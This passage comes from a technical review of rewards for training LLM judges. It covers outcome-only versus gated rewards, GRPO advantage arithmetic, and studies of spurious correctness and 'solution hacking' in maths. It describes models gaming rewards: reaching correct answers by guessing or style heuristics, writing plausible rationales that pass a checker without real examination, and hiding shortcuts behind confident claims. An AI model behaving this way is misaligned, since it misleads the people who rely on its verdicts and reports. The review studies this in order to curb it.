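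There is better evidence that swapping the evaluator changes little. Wang, Liu and colleagues scored the same judges with a Qwen model and with DeepSeek-R1, and the two sets of averages were almost identical (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Judges also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). These results support using Rationale Consistency to compare models, but they are weaker evidence that any individual match is correct, since errors can cancel out in an average.

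Absolute rates are much less dependable. On HelpSteer3, Wang, Wang and colleagues found a flawed rationale behind 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, while Lai and colleagues found one behind 12.4%. The two audits used different references, pass rules and graders, and may have sampled different pairs. The judges in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the rates describes the models of late 2026.

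### Why a failed rationale is not proof of guessing

Random guessing cannot fully explain RRM-32B's results on HelpSteer3. The judge reached the correct verdict on 74.7% of pairs, but its rationale failed in 59.0% of those cases, or 44.1% of all pairs. If all of these verdicts were correct guesses between two options, there should be about as many incorrect guesses, but the judge was wrong on only 25.3% of pairs. At least 18.8 of the 44.1 percentage points must therefore come from a method more accurate than chance.

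A judge may reach the correct verdict with a rationale that doesn't match the reference because it used a style rule that happens to predict the labels, because it found a sound reason that the reference lacks, or because a fault influenced its verdict but was left out of the written rationale. The audit can't distinguish these possibilities, which call for different remedies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct verdict with a failed rationale on 9.7% of pairs and a wrong verdict on 21.6%. Guessing could account for all its failed rationales, but the numbers don't show that it does.

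Audits can also miss guesses. A judge that picks an answer at random and then writes a plausible case for it will sometimes name the fault that the annotators had in mind. The rationale then passes the audit, even though it played no part in the verdict.

### Right answers by unsound routes in mathematics

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with known answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution, and correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. The team attributes this to the large number of possible answers. Two other studies suggest the finding holds for ordinary problems but not for hard ones.

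*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks, including MATH-500. The most common flaw behind a correct answer was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 (34 cases). In another 21 cases, the solution jumped from confused working to the right result, which the researchers call a miracle step. In a set of 403 correct answers from this model, human annotators judged 152 (38%) unsound.

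The gap was large on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model found the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but produced a solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as sound on only 26.7%. Gemini was somewhat too strict. Of the 403 labelled answers, people considered 251 sound, and Gemini rejected 41 of those. The true gap is probably smaller, but the human labels confirm that the problem is real.

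Memorization may explain some of these cases. The researchers made the model answer immediately, without working, and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the miracle-step cases and 63% of the other unsound solutions. They treat this as a correlation because they couldn't check the training data. If the model remembers likely answers, a large answer space does little to prevent correct guesses, because the model is choosing from a short list.

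Stronger models showed the same flaws on 32 selected questions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose questions on which every correct answer from the small model had unsound reasoning, so these are not general error rates. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The only solution is a = 1/2, b = 1, and the hard part is proving that there are no others. Claude 4 Sonnet found this pair by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and declared it the only one.

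*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It defines "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer while replacing an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or stopping a search at the first candidate that fits. An automatic detector found it in 2.2% of solutions to common maths problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very hard questions. Among answers that counted as correct, the rate ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. The low rate on common problems agrees with the MATH-500 result.

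Ren and colleagues' definition of a hack covers more than unsound reasoning. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies candidates until the product matches. They count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the question was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so if the primality tests are right, the match proves the answer.

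The detector is also imprecise. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, and the detector agreed with them on 75.4%. It found 61% of the hacks they identified, which is why Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. But by the experts' labels, about a third of the solutions it flagged were clean, so it could overcount where real hacks are rare. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the sample, but that isn't a general rate, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier detector had flagged.

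The rise with difficulty fits the Bayes calculation for guessing and careful work. On a hard problem, careful derivation succeeds less often, while recall or numerical search may still produce the answer, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model derived it carefully. In pairwise judging, a blind guess is right half the time however easy the request, which may be why the audits find so many failed rationales on everyday questions.

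## Gated rewards: the designs and what each rules out

If a judge can reach the right verdict with a worthless rationale, an obvious remedy is to score the rationale as well. This requires a checker (a model or procedure that scores rationales) and a rule for combining its score with the verdict's. Let V be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and let C be the checker's score, from 0 to 1. The simplest rule is an additive reward, aV + bC, where the developer chooses the weights a and b. A gated reward is zero, or only a base amount, unless some condition is met.

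### The case against adding the scores

In a weighted sum, one score can make up for the other. Suppose both weights are 1, and one output picks the landlord email with no repair request but gives a rationale smooth enough to pass the checker. It earns 1, the same as an output that picks the right email and gives a bad reason. On a hard pair, a group of eight might contain two correct verdicts with failed rationales and six wrong verdicts, three with rationales that pass and three with rationales that fail. GRPO then gives the two correct verdicts and the three wrong ones whose rationales passed the same advantage, +0.77, so the update makes those three wrong verdicts more likely.

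Making b (the reward for a passing rationale) smaller than a (the reward for a correct verdict) ensures that a wrong verdict always earns less than a correct one. GRPO can still reinforce wrong verdicts, though, because it compares outputs only within their group. If all eight verdicts in a group are wrong and four of the rationales pass, four outputs earn b and four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both b/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive b. On the hardest pairs, even a tiny b therefore trains the judge to argue better for the wrong answer.

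With an outcome gate, all eight outputs in that group earn 0 whichever checker is used, so the reward produces no update. How much the gate matters in practice depends on the checker. If the checker compares the rationale with a reference that argues for the labelled answer, few rationales for the other answer will pass even without the gate. If it rates the rationale alone, for clarity or plausibility, many might pass.

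### A bonus for correct verdicts only

Wang, Wang and colleagues use an outcome gate with a bonus:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has an invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda C & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. C is 1 if the F1 score for overlap between the rationale's core points and those of the human critique is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5-mini makes this comparison during training because it costs much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matched the label on 42 of the 49 hand-labelled rationales, and Gemini matched it on 45.

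The −1 penalty makes an unreadable verdict score lower than a wrong one. As a side effect, GRPO can reinforce wrong verdicts. If seven verdicts in a group of eight are wrong and the eighth output is malformed, each wrong verdict gets an advantage of +0.38 just because it is readable.

Human critiques are scarce. In the team's main training set, only 36,255 of 164,062 pairs have them. For the rest, they train a second model, the MetaRM, which starts from the same base model as the judge but outputs a number instead of text. It reads the request, the two answers and the judge's rationale, and predicts the total reward, from 0 to 1 + λ. For a correct verdict, the judge then receives

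$$R = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R}_{\text{meta}} - 1),$$

where R̂_meta is the prediction. If λ is 0.5, a prediction of 1.3 pays 1.3, while a prediction of 0.6 pays the base reward of 1. A mistaken checker can therefore cost a correct verdict its bonus but never its base reward, which is an attraction of this design when the checker is only a rough guide. The drawback is that a lucky guess also keeps its base reward.

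### Requiring both a correct verdict and a sound rationale

A joint gate pays nothing for a lucky guess whose rationale fails. Wang, Liu and colleagues build one by multiplying the two scores, R = V × C. If either is 0, so is the reward. Their C is average precision, a measure from search-engine evaluation that depends on the order of a list:

$$C = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

Here |R_h| is the number of points the human annotators made, I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of those points and 0 if not, and P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. As in the team's audit, each reason can match only one human point.

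In the landlord example, the annotators made two points about email B. It leaves out the baby and doesn't ask for a repair. Suppose the judge lists the missing request, then the tidy layout of A, then the missing baby. The matches are at ranks 1 and 3, where P@k is 1 and 2/3, so C is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. If the judge lists the layout first, C falls to (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. F1 would be 0.80 for both lists because it ignores order. Wang, Liu and colleagues chose average precision because it rewards a judge for listing the decisive reasons first, and they expect it to give a smoother training signal.

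Average precision rarely drops when a judge adds reasons to the end of its list, and an extra reason might match a human point. A judge that lists both human points and then adds ten irrelevant reasons still has an average precision of 1, whereas its F1 drops to 0.29. A fixed list length prevented this padding in the audit, but the team did not impose that limit during training.

Lai and colleagues give the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale passes the check from their audit, and 0 otherwise. Using Gemini 3 Pro to grade rationales throughout training would have been too expensive, so they chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open model whose grades agreed with Gemini's at an F1 of 0.91 on RewardBench 2 and about 0.84 on the other two datasets. Gemini still wrote all the reference rationales for training.

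The two joint gates differ in how they treat a short but adequate rationale. If the annotators listed four faults and the judge names only the decisive one, average precision gives the rationale 0.25. A yes/no checker can give the same rationale full marks if it recognizes that the fault is decisive, but it gives no extra reward for a more complete answer.

A joint gate can also protect judges that give scores. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of mathematical proofs, called a verifier. It reads one proof, describes any faults, and gives a score s′ of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians supplied the true scores, s. The initial reward was 1 − |s′ − s| if the output had the required format. The judge could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the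 right score, even if the faults it described did not exist.

To close it, the researchers asked experts to rate the judge's analyses and trained a checker, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It assesses whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score. The new reward is a product of three factors:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

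R_format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 if it doesn't, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. An analysis that the meta-verifier scores at 0 gets no reward, even when the proof's score is exactly right.

The middle factor penalizes errors less than a gate on a two-way verdict does, because a score that is off by 0.5 still earns half credit. This encourages hedging. If the three true scores are equally common, always answering 0.5 earns an average of 0.67 from this factor, while choosing at random earns 0.56. The meta-verifier makes hedging risky, since a judge that gives 0.5 to a flawless proof has to invent a minor fault to justify the score.

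### An additive reward with an independent check

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, kept the weighted sum but restricted what the checker sees. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria for the pair, gives a local verdict on each (A, B or a tie), and then gives its final verdict. The checker is a small separate model, which they call a probe. It receives the request, the two answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer does better on that criterion. It sees neither the judge's final verdict nor its other local verdicts, nor the rest of the criteria. The reward is

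$$R = 1.0\,V + 1.0 \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i^{p}] + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}},$$

where m is the number of criteria, ℓᵢ is the judge's local verdict on criterion i, ℓᵢᵖ is the probe's, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. R_fmt rewards a well-formed output.

This design targets a judge that picks a winner and then marks every criterion in the winner's favour. Suppose a judge comparing two emails to a landlord prefers A and says that A wins on including the facts, asking for a repair and being brief. If the probe, given one criterion at a time, agrees on the first two but chooses B on brevity, the judge earns 2/3 for its local verdicts instead of 1. Fluent prose doesn't help the judge, because the reward depends only on whether its short answers match the probe's. The researchers trained the probe on single-criterion examples and froze it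 before reinforcement learning so that it could not adapt to the judge.

The judge can still make up for a low score on one component with a high score on the other. With valid format, a wrong final verdict with full agreement on the criteria earns 1.2, the same as a correct verdict with no agreement. The judge also writes its own criteria, so it could raise its agreement with the probe by choosing ones with obvious answers, such as which email has a subject line. A separate term in the training objective works against this by strengthening the parts of the judge's output to which the same model assigns higher probability when it is also given a reference list of criteria.

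An additive reward makes sense when the second component is worth having by itself. Shao and colleagues use one to train a different model, which writes a proof and then grades it, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. A model that writes a false proof and correctly marks it as false can get 0.24, while one that marks the same proof as correct gets nothing. A full gate on the proof would give both models 0 and remove the incentive to report mistakes. But it's hard to see what a developer gains from a judge that argues persuasively for the worse answer.

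### A coin toss, a style rule and careful checking

The invented behaviours from the theory section show the average reward each design gives. The chance of a correct verdict, p, is 0.50 for tossing a coin, 0.70 for always choosing the neater answer and 0.75 for careful checking. Coin-tossing and the neatness rule produce rationales with no real examination behind them, and q is the chance that such a rationale passes the checker. For simplicity, the table assumes that careful checking always produces a rationale that passes, that q is the same for correct and wrong verdicts, and that every output has a valid format. When V and C can only be 0 or 1, the three products and yes/no tests described above all become the same joint gate.

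| Reward | Average for an unsupported rationale | Coin toss | Neater answer | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | p | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Additive, equal weights | p + q | 0.50 + q | 0.70 + q | 1.75 |
| Outcome gate with bonus | p(1 + λq) | 0.50 + 0.50λq | 0.70 + 0.70λq | 0.75 + 0.75λ |
| Joint gate | pq | 0.50q | 0.70q | 0.75 |

The outcome gate gives wrong verdicts a reward of 0, however well written they are. It still rewards guessing, since every lucky guess earns at least 1, but it can widen the gap in average reward between behaviours. If λ is 0.5 and no unsupported rationale passes, careful checking averages 1.125 and the neatness rule averages 0.70, a gap of 0.425 instead of 0.05.

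Under the joint gate, the coin-tosser averages 0.5q, so the gate's protection depends entirely on the checker. That average is 0.05 at q = 0.1 and rises to 0.45 at q = 0.9, almost as much as with no gate. The neatness rule can even score higher than careful checking if the checker also rejects sound rationales. If only 80% of sound rationales pass, careful checking averages 0.60, and the neatness rule averages more once q exceeds about 0.86. Training also changes q, because it reinforces whatever kind of unsupported rationale gets past the checker.

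In this table, the additive reward ranks careful checking well ahead of the other two whenever q is low. It works less well when a judge can raise one score by neglecting the other. For example, a careful but terse judge might be right on 75% of pairs and have 60% of its rationales pass, while another judge picks verdicts by coin toss but has learned to write rationales that pass 95% of the time. The additive reward gives the careful judge 1.35 and the coin-tosser 1.45. The outcome gate with λ = 0.5 reverses the order, giving them 0.98 and 0.74.

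The joint gate also slightly favours the coin-tosser, with a reward of 0.475 against 0.45. It stops a good rationale from compensating for a wrong verdict in the same output, but across many outputs a higher pass rate can still compensate for lower accuracy. Of these designs, the outcome gate with a modest bonus protects accuracy best, but it is also the one that always rewards correct guesses.

### Why a small bonus still puts full pressure on the checker

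A developer who doesn't fully trust the checker might choose the outcome gate and set λ low, at 0.1 or even 0.01. GRPO partly defeats that caution. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct and four of the rationales pass. Four outputs earn 1 + λ and four earn 1, so

$$\text{mean} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \text{std} = \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{\pm\lambda/2}{\lambda/2} = \pm 1.$$

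The advantages are +1 for rationales that pass and −1 for those that fail, whatever the value of λ. A bonus of 0.01 therefore pushes the judge to satisfy the checker as strongly as a bonus of 1 does. This stops being true only when λ is about as small as the constant that implementations add to the denominator. Other ways of calculating the standard deviation change the size of the advantages slightly, but λ still cancels.

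The same cancellation spoils a low-weighted additive reward when all verdicts in a group are wrong. The outcome gate removes it in all-wrong groups but not in all-correct ones, where every reward-driven update comes from the checker. All-correct groups become more common as the judge improves. If the judge is right 75% of the time on a pair, all eight verdicts are correct in about 10% of groups. At 90%, that rises to about 43%.

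The MetaRM version is more exposed to noise because its bonuses are continuous. If the bonuses it predicts for eight correct verdicts differ by no more than 0.02, dividing by their tiny standard deviation still produces advantages of ordinary size, so meaningless differences can affect the judge's training as much as real ones.

λ does matter in groups that also contain wrong verdicts. The table shows the advantages in a group with three correct verdicts whose rationales pass, three correct verdicts whose rationales fail, and two wrong verdicts. For the joint gate, C is 0 or 1.

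| Output | Outcome gate, λ = 0.1 | Outcome gate, λ = 1 | Joint gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, rationale passes | +0.68 | +1.12 | +1.29 |
| Correct verdict, rationale fails | +0.47 | −0.16 | −0.77 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.72 | −1.44 | −0.77 |

At λ = 0.1, the update still encourages a correct verdict with a failed rationale. Above λ = 2/3, the update discourages it because the group's average reward is higher than 1. The joint gate discourages it as strongly as a wrong verdict. The choice of λ determines whether such a response is encouraged or discouraged only in groups that mix correct and wrong verdicts, not in groups where every verdict is correct.

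The joint gate has no λ to lower, and it produces the same +1 and −1 when all verdicts are correct and half the rationales pass. Lai and colleagues trained with PPO instead of GRPO, so this calculation does not apply directly to their runs.

### Sound reasoning that earns nothing

All of these gates treat the label as correct. If the annotator accidentally labelled landlord email B as better, an output that correctly identifies the missing repair request earns 0. In a group where other outputs chose B, it also gets a negative advantage, and the update makes sound reasoning less likely.

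The outcome gate does the same damage as the outcome-only reward. But it also withholds credit that an additive reward might have given, such as some credit for an output that mentions the missing baby but still picks B.

Wang, Wang and colleagues justify their gate with an audit in which wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales, which suggests that the gate discards little sound reasoning. But they measured soundness by similarity to the human critique, which explains why the labelled answer is better. A rationale for the other answer will usually fail that comparison, even if the rationale is right and the annotator is wrong. The audit therefore can't show how much sound reasoning the gate discards.

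Under a joint gate, the judge can get no reward even when its verdict is correct, because the checker, like the audits, can reject a valid reason that is missing from the reference. An outcome-only reward would have given that verdict full credit.

### Groups in which every reward is zero

A stricter gate also leaves more groups with no successes. If each output gets the reward with probability r, all eight rewards are 0 with probability (1 − r)⁸. On a hard pair where the judge is right half the time, this happens in only 0.4% of groups under the outcome-only reward. If one in five of the correct verdicts also has a rationale that passes, a yes/no joint gate lowers r to 0.1, and about 43% of groups get no reward, so they provide no training signal on the pairs where the judge most needs to improve.

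In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) describe this problem for models that solve maths problems. When all rewards in a group are equal, the update contains only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. They warn that this can undo earlier learning on hard problems. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset produced only zero rewards, as did 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. Pairwise judging normally avoids this because even guesses succeed half the time, but a joint gate removes that protection when it stops rewarding guesses.

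Their remedy, VeriGate, uses a second source of feedback only when the main reward is silent. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, nothing is added. If every answer is wrong, a separate model scores the individual steps of each solution. VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the same solution:

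$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad \hat{A}_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in solution i, S_i is the solution's number of steps, and c̄ and σ(c) are the average and standard deviation of these sums over all steps in the group. For example, steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get sums of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage, so the update can favour a good opening over a bad ending, and a promising step gets a smaller advantage if nothing useful follows it.

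Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum in a group, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as protection against a model that learns a style that raises its scores everywhere. The protection can fail when solutions differ in length. If a style raises the score of each step by 0.1, the sum for the first step rises by 1.0 in a ten-step solution but by only 0.5 in a five-step one, so the longer solution gains more.

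Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, and using it for judges would take some care. A joint gate can give every output in a group zero because all the verdicts are correct but no rationale passes, or because all the verdicts are wrong. When the verdicts are correct, ranking the rationales by a finer score would restore a useful signal. When they are wrong, the same ranking would reward the best argument for the wrong answer, which the gate was meant to prevent. A developer could avoid this by ranking only the outputs with correct verdicts.

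VeriGate also would not replace a check on the judge's rationales. In mixed groups it uses only the outcome reward, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful verdict.

Graded scores such as average precision reduce the number of all-zero groups without needing a fallback, because a rationale that matches one of several human points earns some reward. Another option is to select training pairs by how often the judge gets them right. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had their judge try each pair eight times and kept only the pairs it judged correctly two to six times. If those success rates hold during training, all eight verdicts will be the same in at most about 10% of groups.

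That filter suits the additive reward, but it would need changing for a joint gate. If the judge is right about a pair half the time but never gives a sound reason, the pair would pass the filter and then earn zero reward on every attempt. Filtering on the joint reward would remove that pair, and the judge would then get no practice on cases where it can guess the answer but can't explain it.

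## Training comparisons: rewarding the verdict alone against checking the reasons too

The audits compared judges that differ in size, origin and training, so they can't show what a particular reward does to a judge's reasons. Training comparisons come closer. Researchers train one copy of a model with the outcome-only reward and another with a reward that also depends on the rationale, then give both the same test. In most of these experiments, the outcome-only copy chose the right answer more often than the untrained model but gave worse reasons. One experiment on mathematics found the opposite.

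### One training recipe with two rewards

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. They followed the training recipe of RRM-32B, the judge with the highest spurious correctness in the audits, and changed only the reward. They trained one copy of each model with the outcome-only reward and the other with the joint gate, which multiplies the verdict score by how well the judge's list of reasons matches the annotators' points. Both copies learned from HelpSteer3. A fast Qwen model matched the reasons during training and DeepSeek-R1 matched them in the final test, so the judges could not succeed just by fitting the quirks of one evaluator.

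| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Joint gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| Reasons that only praise one answer | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

With the outcome-only reward, Rationale Consistency fell by 16% of its starting value on HelpSteer3 and by 30% on creative writing, which was not in the training data. The joint gate raised it by almost half on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.0141 on creative writing, a rise that may be due to chance because the test has only 207 pairs. The gate seems mainly to have prevented a decline on unfamiliar material, while most of the improvement was on the kind of data the judge was trained on.

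Both copies earned almost the same outcome reward throughout training, but the outcome-only copy's match with the annotators' points fell steadily and ended about 24% below the gated copy's. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would have thought the two runs equivalent.

The copies did differ on two harder tests. RM-Bench checks whether a judge can spot small differences in content when the style of the answers varies. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

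| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, outcome-only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, joint gate | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| 30B, outcome-only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B, joint gate | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues write that both models gained more than 7 points on JudgeBench, but their table shows gains of 9.1 points for the 14B model and 6.3 for the 30B model. On 350 pairs, that is 32 and 22 more correct verdicts. If the two copies of each model made their mistakes independently, the gain would be about 2.8 standard errors for the 14B model and about 2 for the 30B model, which makes the 14B result firmer. These standard errors account for chance in the choice of test pairs, but not for differences between training runs.

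They also point to large gains on code as a sign that the gated judge checks whether code works. The 30B judge's JudgeBench code score rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but JudgeBench has only 42 code pairs, so the gain is eight more correct verdicts.

The judges earned equal reward in training but differed in accuracy on harder pairs, as one would expect if the outcome-only judge had learned cues that fit HelpSteer3's labels but fail elsewhere. The table omits the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether outcome-only training made them worse at these tests or only helped them less.

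### From specific evidence to general praise

Wang, Liu and colleagues sorted the judge's reasons into three kinds. Some cite concrete evidence, such as the place where an error occurs. Others name a serious-sounding criterion without locating anything, like "the code has a logical error". The rest are generic or about style, like "Response B is more detailed". Before training, most reasons cited evidence. After training with the outcome-only reward, the judge gave more reasons of the other two kinds, while under the joint gate 98.7% of reasons cited evidence.

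DeepSeek-R1 also labelled flaws in individual reasons. Outcome-only training more than tripled the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Reasons about style alone became much more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the answers. The gate brought style-only reasons back to roughly their starting level and nearly eliminated the uncheckable claims.

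The researchers say the decline happened because checking an answer for errors takes work, and a judge that skips it earns about the same reward. But the judge might still have compared the answers internally and only stopped writing the comparison down, since nothing rewarded it for writing. The outcome-only copies scored lower on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which suggests that the checking itself declined, at least in part.

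The near-disappearance of one-sided praise under the gate is less impressive than it looks because the team's reference points list only faults. A reason that only praises an answer matches none of them, and placing it early in the judge's list lowers the reward. In the landlord example, the judge can make the same observation in a form that can earn credit by replacing "A mentions the baby" with "B leaves out the baby". This does not explain the rise to 61.97% under the outcome-only reward, which does not depend on how the judge words its reasons.

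### Spurious correctness at two model sizes

Lai and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using PPO instead of GRPO and identical training settings for both rewards. Their broader dataset combined HelpSteer3's training set with a cleaned selection from an 80,000-pair preference collection, 8,000 code pairs and 10,000 maths pairs. The gated copies were trained with the yes/no joint gate, with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. The table gives the spurious correctness, in percent, that Gemini 3 Pro found in the final test.

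| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, joint gate | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, joint gate | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

At 14B, outcome-only training raised spurious correctness by seven to nine points on every benchmark. At 8B, spurious correctness changed little, and it fell slightly on HelpSteer3. The 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, which raised the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a passing rationale from 62.4% to 66.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that optimizing for the outcome alone encourages superficial heuristics, but their 14B results support this far better than their 8B results do. The larger model's reasons may have had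 more room to worsen because they were better to begin with, though one result at each size can't establish that.

The counting argument from the audits, by which lucky guesses should come with about as many wrong verdicts, shows more about what happened at 14B. On HelpSteer3, the figures are:

| 14B judge | Correct verdict, failed rationale | Wrong verdict | Excess over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
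| Before training | 29.6% | 25.9% | 3.7 points |
| Outcome-only | 35.4% | 24.5% | 10.9 points |
| Joint gate | 22.3% | 23.7% | none |

After outcome-only training, the judge reached the correct verdict on at least 10.9% of all pairs by some method better than guessing, but without giving reasons that passed the check. This would happen if the judge had learned to prefer a style that predicts the labels, or if it found good reasons but no longer wrote them down. With the gate, guessing could in principle explain all the remaining failures.

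In five of the six comparisons, the gated copy's accuracy was within a point of the outcome-only copy's, so better reasons don't guarantee noticeably better verdicts. The exception was the 14B judge on RewardBench 2, where the gated copy scored 92.0% and the outcome-only copy 88.1%. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw larger gains, but on different tests.

Some of the improvement in the reasons may come from familiarity with the references. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them for both training and testing, so the gated judge was trained to cite the kinds of reason that Gemini cites. Gemini's references for HelpSteer3 were based on human comments, while those for PPE-Preference were generated from the label alone. If familiarity explained all of the improvement, the gain should be much larger on PPE-Preference than on HelpSteer3. The gains over outcome-only training at 14B are similar, at 18.8 and 17.7 points,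 which suggests that the gated judge also moved closer to what the annotators noticed.

### What the gate left behind

Even so, the gated 14B judge failed the rationale check on 29.2% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, and the gated 8B judge on 34.6%, although the joint gate gave no reward for such outputs throughout training. RM-R1-Qwen-32B, a larger judge trained without a gate, failed on 32.9%, almost matching the 14B judge. GPT-5 with extended reasoning failed on only 11.7%. The base model therefore matters at least as much as the gate.

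Several things could explain why so much remained. Training can only reinforce what the judge already does some of the time. If the judge misses a subtle bug in every sampled output, no output earns the reward, so training doesn't push it towards finding the bug. On easier pairs, GPT-OSS-120B may have accepted rationales that Gemini then rejected, since the two checkers agreed on HelpSteer3 only at an F1 of about 0.84. Some of the failed rationales are also probably sound but cite a fault that the reference lacks. A stronger base model would help with the missed bugs, and better references would help the checker recognize sound rationales.

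### Better local verdicts without a gate

Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement with STEP-GRM and its additive reward. The judge first learned to write criteria, local verdicts and a final verdict by imitating 20,000 evaluations from a much larger Qwen model. It then went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 5,000 further pairs.

The full method adds the probe's check on each local verdict, and reference criteria that guide what the judge compares, to the outcome reward. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with only one of these additions, and tested all of them on HelpSteer3's validation pairs against evaluations derived from human feedback. In the table, Process Consistency measures how well the judge's criteria match the ones people used, and Local Accuracy is the share of local verdicts on the matching criteria that are correct. All figures are percentages.

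| Training | Verdict accuracy | Process Consistency | Local Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then outcome-only reward | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then outcome reward and reference criteria | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Then outcome reward and probe | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Then all three | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only training made final verdicts more accurate but local verdicts less accurate. In one training run where Chen and colleagues left out the probe's reward, final verdicts kept improving while the judge's agreement with the probe dropped sharply.

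The probe accounts for most of the gain in Local Accuracy. Reference criteria led the judge to compare the answers on more of the points that people cared about. But without the probe, only the final verdict earned a reward, and the judge's local verdicts were still less accurate than before reinforcement learning.

People's feedback, not the probe, supplied the reference answers in this test. If the judge had learned to imitate the probe's mistakes, it would have agreed with the probe more often without improving on this test. One weakness is that Local Accuracy covers only criteria that match a human one, so each row uses a somewhat different set of questions.

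The full method had the highest verdict accuracy of the five, which suggests that the additive reward did not do much harm by reinforcing wrong verdicts. On two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, its 4-billion-parameter version averaged 79.7%, against 78.3% for outcome-only training. The way Chen and colleagues selected training pairs may have helped, because it keeps all-wrong groups rare, and those are the worst case for an additive reward. They did not train a gated version of STEP-GRM, so it's unknown whether a gate would have done better.

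### Judges of mathematical proofs

Shao and colleagues report that adding the meta-verifier's rating to their proof judge's reward raised the average quality of the judge's analyses on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before.

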